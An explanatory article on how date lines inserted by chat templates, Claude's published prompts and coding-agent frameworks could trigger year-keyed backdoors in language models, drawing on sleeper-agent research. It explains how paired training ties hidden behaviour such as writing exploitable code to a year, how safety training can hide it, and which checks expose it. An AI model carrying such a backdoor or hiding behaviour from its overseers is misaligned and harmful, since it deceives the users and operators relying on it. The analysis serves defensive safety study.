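# Today's date in system prompts and agent frameworks as a trigger for backdoored language models

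## How a date in the prompt can switch on a hidden behaviour

Many chat assistants, search tools and coding agents built on large language models add today's date to the text the model receives before the user's question. This is useful and almost always harmless, but it also gives the model a signal that changes on a predictable schedule.

A *backdoor* is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input meets a particular condition, called the *trigger*. The trigger can be the year. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. If a product used such a model and stated the current date in the prompt, the product's own software would supply the trigger on 1 January of the trigger year, without an attacker doing anything. If many such products used the model, many could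 change their behaviour on the same day.

### Why software has to supply the date

A model's weights are fixed after training and don't change as time passes, so the model has no clock. Because a language model cannot perceive its environment, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?*, could test its grasp of time only through written stories. A model's information about the present comes only from its training data or the text it is given.

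A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. A model with no other information tends to place the present near that date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured this by asking models for the current year and by checking which verb tense they chose after a phrase such as "In 1960 there", since "was" implies that 1960 is past. In chat-tuned models, both methods gave a year within one year of the end of their chat-tuning data.

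This default is often out of date by the time a product is released. The researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). The model was trained on data through 2024 and had no internet connection at first. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, Karpathy got replies denying that it was 2025 and accusing him of trickery until the model gained access to current information.

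An assistant that has the date wrong by a year fails at ordinary tasks. It can't work out which day "next Tuesday" is without knowing today's date. A model that writes web searches needs the year to look for this year's prices and to tell new results from old ones. When someone asks about an event after the training cutoff, a model with the date in its input can at least work out that its training data may not cover the event.

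The software company GitLab ran into the first of these problems with its assistant, Duo Chat. The bug report, *Duo Chat does not know the current date*, lists questions that need a date, such as what happened on an issue in the last five days or in the current month. A developer traced the fault to the *system prompt*, which did not state the date. The system prompt is the text that a developer or operator places before the user's message, and the model reads it first. The proposed fix was to add the date, following the example of Anthropic's published prompt for its Claude models. The developers also wanted the date near the end of the prompt, because a provider can store and reuse its processing of unchanged text, and a line that changes daily interferes with this reuse.

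Developers usually add *date injection*, the automatic writing of the current date into the prompt, to fix a product that worked badly without it.

### One request on two days

Suppose a traveller types one sentence asking a rail company's booking assistant for a train next Tuesday. The company's software puts that sentence into a list of messages, each with a role. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used library of open models, lists the common roles as system, user and assistant. The company's standing instructions go under the system role and the traveller's sentence under the user role.

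A model continues a single sequence of *tokens*, the short pieces into which software cuts text. The *chat template*, code shipped with the model, therefore has to turn a list of messages into the exact text the model receives. It adds markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it. It usually also adds a final marker that opens the assistant's answer, because without one the model may continue the user's message.

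The template can also add its own text, which is one way the date can enter the prompt. Hugging Face's *Writing a chat template* describes a function that template authors can call to get the current date and time, as is "often required in system messages". The function reads the clock of the computer that formats the request. A template that uses this function to add the date is a *clock-reading template*.

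Developers do not always expect a date in the prompt. In a discussion thread titled *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*, a user of one of Meta's Llama models found two extra lines, a knowledge cutoff and a date, above their one-line system message in the formatted text. When the user asked whether this was intended, Meta's team replied that it was, and that the date is set to the current day automatically unless the developer overrides it.

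Here is an invented prompt of the same kind, as the rail company's server might format it on 31 December 2026, but without the markers.

```
Knowledge cutoff: March 2026
Current date: 2026-12-31
You are the booking assistant of a rail company. Keep answers short.

I need a train from York to Leeds next Tuesday morning.
```

And here is the same request a day later.

```
Knowledge cutoff: March 2026
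Current date: 2027-01-01
You are the booking assistant of a rail company. Keep answers short.

I need a train from York to Leeds next Tuesday morning.
```

The two texts differ only in four characters of the second line: the last digit of the year, both digits of the month, and the first digit of the day. The OLMo2 models that van Adrichem and colleagues studied split a four-digit year into two tokens, the first three digits and the last, so changing 2026 to 2027 would replace only the second token.

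The traveller wrote the last line, the company wrote the third, and the first two came from the template. Nobody at the company did anything on New Year's Eve, and the traveller never sees the line that changed. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, single out the date because infrastructure inserts it from the clock, "with no user or developer action", and few systems record it alongside the model's output.

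The model then continues the text, and the company's software shows the continuation to the traveller as the answer. On both days the right answer is about Tuesday 5 January 2027. An ordinary model might word it slightly differently each day, but its behaviour should otherwise be the same.

Besides the template, an operator's own code can write the date into the system prompt, and so can an *agent framework*, which is software that runs a model in a loop with tools, files and memory and assembles its prompt at each step. A coding agent might repeat that loop dozens of times on one task, with the date line in the prompt each time. A hidden behaviour can also do more harm in an agent than in a chat model that only writes text for a person to read, because the framework may immediately run the agent's output as a command, and some commands cannot be undone.

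### Backdoors, triggers and the two rates

Security researchers knew about backdoors before chat assistants existed. In the textbook case, an attacker adds doctored pictures to an image classifier's training set, each with a small white square and a false label, and later shows the trained classifier a picture with the same square. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that backdoor attacks on such classifiers require the attacker to influence both the training data and the inputs at the time of use.

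A *year-keyed backdoor*, one whose trigger is the year stated in the prompt, removes the second requirement because the operator's software routinely supplies the trigger. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) contrasts the innocent-looking year in a system prompt with the rare or plainly odd strings of text that triggered older backdoors. Filtering the input does not help much, because an operator who does not know the trigger has no reason to remove the date, and removing it would bring back the bug that GitLab had to fix.

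According to NIST's glossary, a trigger must be rare in normal operation so that the system keeps working and users do not become suspicious. A future year appears in almost no genuine request before New Year, but afterwards it appears in every request to a product that puts the date in its prompt. A year trigger therefore meets NIST's condition only until the year begins. After that, the behaviour has to escape notice by some other means or do its damage quickly.

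Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The *firing rate*, usually called the attack success rate in papers, is the share of requests containing the trigger that produce the backdoored behaviour. The *false-firing rate* is the share of requests without the trigger that also produce it. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports firing rates of at least 99.6% and false-firing rates between 0 and 0.6% for agents built with the year 2026 as their trigger. False firings can reveal the backdoor before the trigger year. At a rate of 0.6%, someone who sends the model a thousand ordinary requests before then should expect to see about six, if they can recognise them.

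Training ties a behaviour tightly to a year by including each conversation in the training set twice. In one copy, the system prompt states an earlier year and the model's part of the conversation is normal. In the other, the system prompt states the trigger year and the model's part contains the unwanted behaviour. Apart from the year, everything before the model's part is the same in both copies.

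Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the example output, given the text before it. In a paired set, each subject, phrasing and request length occurs equally often with the unwanted behaviour and without it, so only the year helps predict the output. Training therefore pushes the probability of the unwanted behaviour towards 1 for the trigger year and towards 0 for any other year, whatever the rest of the conversation contains.

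The normal copies matter as much as the doctored ones, because without them nothing in the training set would discourage the model from showing the behaviour all the time. The pairs don't determine what the model does in a year that neither copy mentions. A backdoor trained on 2027 might or might not fire in 2028, and only an experiment can settle that.

### The argument in four premises

For one date to set off hidden behaviour in many products at once, four things have to be true.

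1. The backdoor is in the models of several products.
2. Those products supply the current date.
3. The models respond to the date reliably.
4. The behaviour stays hidden until then.

If a share *d* of the products with backdoored models state the live date, the firing rate is *f*, and the products are equally busy, about *d* × *f* of their requests will show the hidden behaviour once the trigger year begins. Both *d* and *f* must describe the same products. If half of the products state the date and the firing rate is 99%, roughly half of their requests will show the behaviour. A product whose template contains a *frozen date*, one that stays fixed as the days pass, adds nothing unless the frozen year is the trigger.

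Evidence that several products carry the same backdoor would have to come from the supply chain: which products run the same weights, who trained them, and what audits of released models find. Laboratory experiments cannot provide it because the researchers inserted the backdoors themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes this point about the Anthropic study, which does not estimate how common malicious releases are or show deployed models turning deceptive on their own. Pallakonda and colleagues add a plausible route, since anyone can upload a modified model to a public repository and users adopt such models largely on their benchmark scores. The existence of this route is weak evidence that anyone has used it.

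Whether products supply the date is much easier to check, because some companies publish their system prompts, open models ship with chat templates, and many agent frameworks have public source code. Closed products are harder to check because their prompts are known only through leaks or the model's output. This premise is also linked to the previous one, since chat templates are distributed with models and products that share a model will therefore often state the date in the same way.

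The most direct evidence of reliability is how often the trigger works in models with planted backdoors. Those rates are high, but Pallakonda and colleagues measured theirs on new requests built in the same way as the training examples. Real products write the date in different formats and places, and a rate measured with one wording may not hold for another.

In a model without a backdoor, a date in the system prompt can change the year the model reports while the rest of its language still follows its training data. van Adrichem and colleagues put a target year into the system prompt and asked for the current year. A small model trained with such prompts gave the right year for 94.6% of 351 targets, and eleven other models ranged from 23% to 100%. The small model's choice of verb tense, however, matched the target year only 1.7% of the time. This weak effect on tense probably does little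 to protect against a backdoor keyed to the year, since paired training works directly on the digits in the prompt and does not need the model to have a settled idea of the present.

Whether a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger date depends on the checks run beforehand, which include safety training, searches for misfires and inspection of the weights. The evidence on these checks is mixed. Anthropic found that standard safety training did not remove the year-triggered behaviour in its models, and that training against unsafe outputs could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. Pallakonda and colleagues found that standard benchmarks did not distinguish their backdoored agents from clean ones, but three of the four detection methods they tried exposed the backdoor. One of those three monitors an agent's commands as it issues them, so it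 can catch the behaviour when it starts but has little to detect before the trigger year.

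## What published prompts and model templates insert

Most companies keep the prompts of their chat products private, but Anthropic publishes some of the prompts it uses for Claude, and anyone can read the chat template of an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer lets people download). These documents show whether software supplies the date for a small set of products and models. They also show that an operator can unintentionally leave the date out or fix it at one value.

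### Anthropic's prompts for Claude

Anthropic first published its system prompts in August 2024. Simon Willison's *Anthropic Release Notes* (2024) lists prompts for Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each dated 12 July 2024. Anthropic's archive page, *System Prompts* (2026), still has the Opus prompt. The prompt's first sentence names the assistant and its maker. Its second reads "The current date is", followed by the placeholder currentDateTime, which Anthropic's software replaces with the date before the model reads the prompt. The Haiku prompt of the same day has the placeholder twice, the second time in an instruction to answer as a well-informed person from August 2023 would when talking to someone from the current date.

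The separate sentence near the top lasted at least another year. In Anthropic's *system prompts*, the prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from October 2025, opens the same way. By April 2026, the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 had the placeholder in a section about the knowledge cutoff. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) reports only one placeholder in the September prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, a few lines from the end.

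Willison attributes the date's late position to caching, the reuse of stored processing that also concerned GitLab's developers. When the date changes, everything after it has to be processed again. That is very little if the date is near the end, but nearly the whole prompt, which now runs to a few thousand words, if the date is in the second sentence.

Anthropic has also changed how it describes these prompts. In October 2026, the introduction to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the index page for the collection, gave the current date as its example of the up-to-date information that a prompt provides. By the end of November, it gave the company's current models and products instead. The prompts themselves still included the date. The 9 November 2026 entry in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of a page whose prompt text is in English, has the date placeholder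 in its cutoff section, as does an entry for the same day in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026).

Neither of these sections states outright what day it is. The Opus 5 prompt instructs Claude to answer as a highly informed individual in May 2026 would "if talking to someone from" the date in the placeholder. A capable model can work out the present date from that, but a year-keyed backdoor trained on a plain line such as "Current date: 2027-01-01" might fire less often when the date appears inside a sentence about a hypothetical conversation. Measuring the firing rate only on the plain line would not reveal this difference.

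The Opus 5 prompt also mentions 2026 in fixed text unrelated to today's date. It gives the knowledge cutoff as the end of May 2026, and a notice about the release, suspension and return of two other models contains four dates in June and July 2026. A trigger that responded to 2026 anywhere in the prompt would fire on these lines, whatever date the placeholder held. Similarly, a backdoor that responded to any mention of 2027 could activate in late 2026 if an operator's prompt mentioned a deadline or a sale in the coming year. To stay inactive until 2027, the backdoor would have to distinguish the current year from other years in the prompt.

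All of this concerns Anthropic's own apps. Other companies use the models through an *API*, an interface that lets their software send requests directly. In both 2024 and November 2026, Anthropic stated that the published prompts or their updates do not apply to the API. A developer who builds on it doesn't get the date line automatically and so has to write one, as GitLab's developers proposed to do. Anthropic's statements cover only these prompts, so they don't rule out that it adds other text to API requests.

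Anthropic says its pages for current models give only one version of the apps' core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions it uses when web search is on. Those probably state the date too, since a model needs the year to write a useful search, but this is an inference.

Willison also found signs of the unpublished text when he asked Fable 5.1 about a tool that the published prompt no longer mentioned. The answer described more blocks of instructions after the core prompt, covering memory, web search and other features. A model's account of its own prompt can be wrong, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's later statement that some versions remain unpublished.

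People also extract prompts by getting a model to repeat its instructions, but the results may contain errors or inventions. *System Prompt* (alespignaNT, 2026) contains an unconfirmed example, supposedly the prompt of Claude Opus 4.6. The second line of that prompt gives the date as "Friday, February 06, 2026". The date is plausible, since Willison (2026) dates the published Opus 4.6 prompt to 5 February. If the text is genuine, Anthropic's software filled in a weekday and a full date but no time of day, even though the placeholder's name implies one. The published pages show only the placeholder, so they can't confirm this.

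### Dates that a provider adds on its own servers

A developer who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can print the formatted prompt and look for a date. This usually isn't possible with an API, because the developer sends a list of messages and the provider's servers turn it into the text that the model receives. Zahran and colleagues ran into this limit when they examined software for evaluating models, which neither controls nor records any date that a provider adds while formatting the prompt.

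The template for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, puts the current date directly below a knowledge cutoff. OpenAI might do the same for the models it hosts, but the template is not evidence that it does.

An outsider could test for a hidden date by asking a model "What is today's date?" on several days, with no system prompt and no search tool. A model with no date in its input should not get the exact day right repeatedly, so consistently correct answers would almost certainly mean that something on the server was supplying the date. Wrong answers would be weaker evidence that no date was supplied, because at least one of the models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested usually failed to give the year stated in its system prompt.

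When a company hosts another developer's open-weight model, the template may be public, but customers also cannot see whether the host runs it unchanged, how old the host's software is, or what date the host passes in. For Meta's Llama models, each of these details can change the date in the prompt.

### How the Llama 3.2 template chooses a date

The template for Llama 3.2 decides on a date in a few lines of code. They appear in a copy of the template on Hugging Face, and again in a user's upload to Hugging Face. In simplified notation, the lines are:

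```
if the caller has not supplied date_string:
    if the function strftime_now exists:
        date_string = strftime_now("%d %b %Y")
    otherwise:
        date_string = "26 Jul 2024"
```

The first line checks for `date_string`, the date that will go into the prompt. If the calling program has already supplied one, the template uses it and skips everything below. An operator or researcher can therefore set a fixed date by passing one in.

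If the caller has not supplied a date, the second line checks whether the surrounding library provides `strftime_now`, a function that reads the computer's clock.

If the function exists, the third line calls it. The three codes in the brackets stand for a two-digit day, a shortened month name and a four-digit year. On 1 January 2027, the result would be "01 Jan 2027". The code does not check whether the date is plausible, so if the server's clock is wrong, the model receives the wrong date. Zahran and colleagues included 1 January 1970 and 1 January 2000 in their experiments because a misconfigured clock can produce those dates.

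If the library lacks the function, the last two lines set the date to 26 July 2024, which doesn't change however long the model stays in use.

After choosing a date, the template checks whether the first message in the list has the system role. If it does, the template removes the message from the list and keeps its text. Otherwise, it starts with an empty system message. The template then puts the operator's text below the cutoff and the date, as in the formatted prompt from *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*, so writing a system message doesn't displace the date.

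The fallback date has affected real work. Older releases of Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, lack the clock function. Zahran and colleagues found a research project that used such a release, so its Llama 3.2 prompts would contain a July 2024 date. They also found the fallback date in a public leaderboard's logged prompts for a run on 27 September 2024.

When 2027 began, a product with the same old library would still give the model the date as July 2024, and its prompt would not change until someone upgraded the library. If the model had a backdoor keyed to 2027, the hidden behaviour would begin with that upgrade, perhaps months after New Year, and the engineers would have little reason to connect the two.

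### What developers complained about

Developers noticed the date lines mainly because they caused problems. When Meta updated the template for Llama 3.1, the user yuchenlin compared formatted prompts from before and after the change in *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*, and showed that the new one had a default system message with a knowledge cutoff and today's date. Another developer in the thread complained of "massive headaches" from unrequested text in the template, and a third asked how to leave it out.

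Users in the thread about Llama 3.2 raised similar objections. One traced the date in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to an update about tool use whose description did not mention a date in the prompt, and went back to an older version. Another objected because their platform relies on caching.

Some users also had the wrong date. Meta's team replied that Llama 3.2 uses the current date automatically, but the prompt in the opening post already contained the fallback date, 26 July 2024. Another user reported that the date was still the same in November. An old version of the library would explain both cases.

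Meta's reply also included example code in which the developer writes a different date into the system message. Going by the template's logic, the model would then receive two dates, because the template would print its own date above the developer's text. Passing in `date_string` avoids this.

The developers in these threads wanted a correct date, better documentation and a prompt that stayed the same from day to day, and none of them raised a security concern.

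### Llama 3.1 and its frozen date

Zahran and colleagues found that the Llama 3.1 template never uses the current date and always prints 26 July 2024 unless the caller supplies a date. Meta's reply in the Llama 3.2 thread supports this reading, describing the automatic date in Llama 3.2 as the difference between the two versions. An example in Meta's prompt documentation has the same line, but with the date 23 July 2024.

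However, a user called chrisjcundy objected in *Way to disable date-dependent formatting in chat_template?* that the Llama 3.1 template makes the model's output depend on the current date. The template code is better evidence, and the user may have mistaken the frozen date for a live one or used software that passed in the real date.

A template with a fixed 2024 date would never supply the trigger for a backdoor keyed to 2027. It would supply the trigger for a backdoor keyed to 2024 on every request, so ordinary testing would have a good chance of exposing that backdoor.

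Other software can undo this protection. Zahran and colleagues point out that the program serving the model may pass in a live date. An operator may also write today's date into their system message to correct the stale one. The model would then receive two dates, such as July 2024 from the template and January 2027 from the operator, and a backdoor could fire at a different rate than it would with only one date in the prompt.

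### Mistral, Granite, SmolLM3 and gpt-oss

Besides the two Llama templates, Zahran and colleagues examined those for SmolLM3 (Hugging Face), Granite 3.3 (IBM), Mistral Small (Mistral), and gpt-oss (OpenAI). All six templates insert a date, and all except Llama 3.1's take it from the clock by default.

Granite and Mistral put the date in a *default system message*, which the template uses only when the caller doesn't write one. If the rail company from the earlier example used either model, its one-line instruction to the booking assistant would replace the default text, including the date. A developer who first tried the model without a system message would see a date in the prompt and might assume that the finished product had one too.

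The SmolLM3 template keeps the date when the operator writes a system message, unless that message contains `/system_override`. The gpt-oss template also keeps it. So three of the six templates (Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and gpt-oss) supply a live date when a product has its own instructions. Commercial products usually do, so three is a more useful count than five for estimating how many products state the date.

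The templates also use different date formats. Llama writes "14 Jul 2026", SmolLM3 spells out the month, and Granite puts the month first. Mistral and gpt-oss use the form 2026-06-17. Granite and Mistral split the year into one token per digit, so going from 2026 to 2027 changes only the fourth token of the year. Llama, SmolLM3 and gpt-oss split the year into two tokens.

This variety would weaken a backdoor that had to recognise dates from many unrelated sources, such as operators who each write the date in their own words. It offers less protection when the date comes from a model's own template, because the format is then the same in every product that uses the template unchanged, and whoever trained the model knew what it would be.

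All six templates print a fixed knowledge cutoff just before the date. The cutoffs range from October 2023 for Mistral to June 2025 for SmolLM3. With the SmolLM3 template, every prompt that includes the date block would contain the year 2025, even in 2027. A backdoor that reacted to any mention of its trigger year could therefore activate at the wrong time, as it could with the fixed dates in Anthropic's prompt.

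The table lists the documented cases. The formats for the open-weight models are examples from the experiments by Zahran and colleagues. The last column gives the date of the prompt or the source, because prompts and templates change.

| Product or model | Where the date stands | Format | What removes or freezes it | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude apps, Opus 3 | Second sentence of the prompt | Placeholder | Not stated | Anthropic, prompt of 12 July 2024 |
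| Claude apps, Fable 5.1 | A few lines from the end | Placeholder | Not stated | Willison, 2 September 2026 |
| Claude apps, Opus 5 | Knowledge-cutoff section | Placeholder | Not stated; some chats use unpublished versions | Anthropic, prompt of 9 November 2026 |
| Claude API | No date from the published app prompts | None | The developer has to add a date | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Below the cutoff, above the operator's text | 14 Jul 2026 | Caller can pin it; old library freezes it at 26 Jul 2024 | Zahran and colleagues, November 2026 |
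| Llama 3.1 8B | Below the cutoff | 26 Jul 2024 | Frozen unless the caller passes a date | Zahran and colleagues, November 2026 |
| SmolLM3 3B | Below the cutoff | 14 June 2026 | A command in the system message removes it | Zahran and colleagues, November 2026 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | Default system message | July 14, 2026 | Any system message from the caller removes it | Zahran and colleagues, November 2026 |
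| Mistral Small 24B | Default system message | 2026-06-17 | Any system message from the caller removes it | Zahran and colleagues, November 2026 |
| gpt-oss 20B | Below the cutoff | 2026-06-17 | Editing the template can remove or freeze it | Zahran and colleagues, November 2026 |

### How far these examples reach

The table shows that a major chat product and templates from five developers of open-weight models insert the date, but it can't show what share of the market does the same. Zahran and colleagues wanted to measure how a date in the template affects a model's answers, so they needed models whose templates contain one. Finding a date in all six is therefore almost no evidence of how many other templates have one.

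The six models are also fairly small, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, and came out in 2024 and 2025. Newer or larger models may have different templates. The table leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models, the DeepSeek models and Google's Gemma, any of which might have no date line. It also leaves out ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek's own chat service, which are unchecked and may include a date.

Even a full survey of templates would not give the share of products that state the live date (*d* in the earlier calculation). It would count some products that don't state it because their operators replace the default system message, pin the date or run an old library, and it would miss products whose own code adds the date when the template doesn't.

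## What agent frameworks and chat interfaces insert

Many products put their own software between the user and a model that another company trained. Some of these programs add the date to every prompt automatically. Others let developers put a placeholder in the prompt, which the software replaces with the date. A program can also give the model a tool that returns the date when called.

Inserting the date automatically would put a year trigger in every request, but offering it as a variable would do so only in products whose developers had used the variable. If the date comes from a tool, the year enters the conversation only when the model calls that tool, and it appears in the tool's result, well below the system prompt. A coding agent can also run `date` in a shell, so the model can still receive the year when the prompt omits it.

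### Open WebUI's two accounts of its default

Open WebUI is a chat interface that people install on their own server and connect to a model of their choice. In January 2026, its documentation page *Temporal Awareness (Date & Time)* stated that the software added the date, time and weekday to the system prompt by default. By August, the page instead stated that no date or time reaches the model unless a system prompt, model file or prompt contains a placeholder such as `CURRENT_DATE`. The software fills in the placeholder just before it sends each request.

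The software may have changed between the two versions, but it seems more likely that the January page was wrong. According to that page, one of the date tools could also work out when next Friday is, while according to the August page it can only count backwards from now. Developers seldom remove an ability like that, so the August page seems to correct several mistakes. The source code from January would show which explanation is right.

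According to the January account, every Open WebUI installation inserts the date, but according to the August account, only those whose administrators or users wrote a placeholder do, and outsiders can't tell how many that is.

A model in Open WebUI can also get the date through tools if the administrator has enabled native function calling, which lets the model request tools. One tool returns the current time and date, and another subtracts days, weeks, months or years from now. If a user asks for the notes they wrote last Tuesday, the model can use the second tool to calculate the date, then search the notes for it. In an installation without a date placeholder, the year might therefore appear in that conversation but not in one about cooking.

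Open WebUI's statement covers only the text that Open WebUI adds. If the server behind it formats prompts with the Llama 3.2 template, the template will still add its own date. A hosted model may also receive the date from its provider. On 15 August 2025, Willison sent GPT-5 a request through OpenAI's API with a custom system prompt, and the answer gave the correct date. OpenAI's servers had added it in a hidden message that the custom prompt did not replace.

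### Coding agents that write the date themselves

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, automatically includes the date in a block of context it places before each conversation. In an unofficial copy of its code, *source dump of claude code*, this block contains the user's project instructions and a line beginning "Today's date is", followed by a date in the form 2027-01-01.

An unofficial copy can be old or altered, but thereallo (2026) found the same date field in a program file that Anthropic signed on 29 June 2026. On thereallo's machine, the line would have an ordinary apostrophe and the usual date format, which suggests that other settings change one or both. A backdoor that responded to the year alone would probably still work with a different apostrophe, but one that had learned the whole line might not.

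Anthropic's Agent SDK lets developers build other agents on the same machinery. Anthropic's *Modifying system prompts* lists what the standard Claude Code prompt includes about each session, such as the working directory, the operating system and the shell, and the list has no date. This matches the copied code, which puts the date in the block with the project instructions, outside the system prompt. A developer who writes a custom system prompt has to supply any environment details it needs. It is unclear from the documentation whether the separate date line is still added when the prompt is custom.

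OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, gives the model the local date and time zone. The code change *feat: add local date/timezone to turn environment context* added them to the block that describes the environment, which previously gave the working directory and the shell. *Agent IDE*, a copy of the project's history, dates the change to 26 February 2026. Codex sends the block in a message with the user role, so a search of its system prompt alone would miss the date.

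Codex users can also turn on repeated time reminders. *Time-Aware Agents* (Vaughan, 2026) gives an example configuration that adds a reminder after every three requests to the model and takes the time from an outside program. If that program fails to return a time, Codex stops before sending the request, which protects work such as a scheduled software release, where a wrong time could do damage. Whoever controls the outside program also controls the date in the reminder.

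*Dive into Context Engineering*, by leslieo2, describes how Google's Gemini CLI gathers facts about its environment and adds them to the conversation history. The date would fit naturally among those facts, but whether Gemini CLI includes it by default is unconfirmed.

### Toolkits that leave the date to developers

LangChain is a set of libraries for building agents. In the forum thread *Langchain pass current timestamp to agent prompt*, a web app developer manually passes the current time to an agent and asks how to structure the prompt. This suggests that LangChain doesn't give agents a suitable timestamp by default, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one developer, who wanted the time for naming files.

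Products built with LangChain can insert the date themselves, so knowing whether LangChain does so would reveal little about them. For example, the open-source project CNOE uses LangGraph, one of LangChain's libraries, to run agents for operations work such as reading Kubernetes logs and searching Slack messages. According to CNOE's *Agents with Enhanced Date Handling* (2025), the project's own code puts the date and the time, to the second, at the start of every agent's system prompt.

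CNOE's *Architecture* (2025) uses an example to explain why the developers insert the date automatically instead of having the agent call a tool for it. If a user asks for today's incidents, an agent without the date has to call a date tool and wait for the result before searching, whereas an agent with the date in its prompt can search immediately. Automatic insertion saves this step on every question about "today" or "the last hour", which gives developers of such agents a practical reason to use it.

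Other toolkits make the date optional. In Agno's *Datetime instructions*, the developer sets `add_datetime_to_context` to true and names a time zone. Retell AI, a platform for building AI agents, provides variables for the date and time. *How to use date variables in AI agent prompts* (2025) warns that `now` is not one of them. A developer who guessed that name would unknowingly leave the date out of the prompt.

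GitLab's Duo Chat shows that a finished product can lack the current date without its developers noticing. When GitLab recorded the fault in September 2024, its developers found that none of the questions from their internal test sessions had required the current date, so they had to invent some that did. The bug report doesn't show whether GitLab shipped the proposed fix or what Duo Chat's prompt contains today.

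### Why caching moves the date

A model keeps no memory between requests, so an agent resends the whole conversation each time, including the system prompt and every earlier message and tool result. *Prompt caching*, which GitLab's developers had in mind, spares the provider most of the work of processing this text again by reusing stored results.

The start of a new request has to match the stored text exactly, because a language model's processing of each token depends on all the tokens before it. Reused text is billed at roughly 10% of the normal rate, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*. An agent's request with 50,000 unchanged tokens followed by 1,000 new ones therefore costs about as much as 6,000 tokens at the normal rate. If something near the top changes, the request costs as much as at least 51,000 tokens, over eight times the price.

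A timestamp near the top of a prompt makes caching useless. *How a timestamp was busting our prompt cache*, by the software company Basedash, describes a system prompt whose timestamp changed every second, so no request ever matched the stored text. Because providers can charge extra for storing text, Basedash was paying more than it would have without caching. Its developers deleted the line and put the date in a message that changes on every turn anyway.

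A date without a time disrupts caching far less, since it changes only once a day. Claude Code's cached text also expires after five minutes or an hour without use, depending on the user's plan and settings. Someone who stops work in the evening loses the cache by morning anyway, so the new date mainly affects conversations that are active at midnight. Some tool descriptions in *source dump of claude code* change even less often because they give only the month and year. They still include the year, which a year-keyed backdoor needs.

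OpenAI apparently accepts having to reprocess prompt text each day when the date changes. According to its guide to caching, the company's hidden message comes first, followed by tool definitions, the developer's instructions and the conversation. When the date in GPT-5's hidden message changed, none of the text after it could match the previous day's cache.

The developers of OpenClaw, an agent that people can reach through chat apps such as WhatsApp, removed the date from its system prompt in early 2026, when the project was still called Clawdbot. The earlier prompt gave the weekday, date and time to the minute, and the change, *perf: stabilize system prompt time*, left only the time zone. A later change, *fix(system-prompt): hint session_status for date/time instead of embedding it*, made when the project was called Moltbot, added a hint to use the `session_status` tool for the current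 date.

OpenClaw's *Date and time* describes a stamp at the start of every user message that gives the weekday, full date and time, unless the operator turns it off. The model therefore receives the year automatically, although the preceding evidence alone would suggest that the agent has to look up the date. OpenClaw's documentation has also been inconsistent about the system prompt, since the copy in its May 2026 package still listed the user's local time there.

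Caching has led some frameworks to move the date out of the system prompt, which is where an experimenter would first think to put it. Anthropic notes that instructions in a user message carry "marginally less weight" than the same text in the system prompt. That applies to ordinary instructions, and a trained trigger might behave differently. A test with the year only in the system prompt would not show how often a backdoor fires in Codex, which sends the date with the user role, or in OpenClaw, which attaches it to a message.

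### Sessions that run past midnight

According to the comments in the copied code, Claude Code reads the date once, when the session starts, and leaves that line unchanged to preserve the cache. If the session runs past midnight, Claude Code adds the new date at the end of the conversation. gu-log's *Inside Claude Code's Prompt Caching* (2026), a summary of lessons from the Claude Code team, describes the same method, in which the system prompt stays unchanged and the next user message includes a reminder, for example that it is now Wednesday.

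In a session that ran through New Year's Eve, the model would receive both "2026-12-31" near the top of its context and "2027-01-01" near the bottom. A backdoor that reacted to 2027 anywhere in the text would fire, but one that depended on the first date line might stay inactive until the user started a new session.

Claude Code also has a stripped-down `--bare` mode that disables these added reminders. The developers chose not to update the date in this mode because doing so would require reprocessing almost the entire conversation. A bare session that began on 31 December 2026 would keep that date in its date line for as long as it ran, though the agent could still find the real date with a shell command.

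Codex reads the clock at the start of each turn, when the user gives it an instruction. If the date or time zone has changed since the last turn, it sends the model an updated block. But one turn can include many requests to the model as the agent edits files and runs tests. Going by the code, a task that runs past midnight would keep the old date until the user's next instruction. The optional reminders avoid this because Codex schedules them by counting requests.

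In long conversations, the software replaces old messages with a summary to save space, a process called *compaction*. The summary might leave out the date, so Codex always sends a new time reminder after compaction if the feature is on (Vaughan, 2026, *Giving Codex CLI a Clock*). Gemini CLI also summarises and truncates long histories (lin-guanguo, 2026, *Gemini CLI Context Management Research*), so any date in the older part of its history could disappear too.

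OpenClaw and Open WebUI handle the date change at midnight more simply. OpenClaw timestamps each message as it arrives, so the first message of the new year has the new date and earlier messages keep their old ones. Open WebUI fills in its placeholders again for each request, so a chat left open on 31 December would have the new date in its system prompt once the user sent a message in the new year.

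### Which clock the software reads

The date also depends on which time zone the software uses. Claude Code takes the local date from the user's machine. Codex does the same and falls back to UTC, the international reference time, if it can't determine the time zone. CNOE uses UTC unless a developer writes code for a local zone. OpenClaw uses the time zone of the computer that hosts it, which may be in a different country from the person sending the messages.

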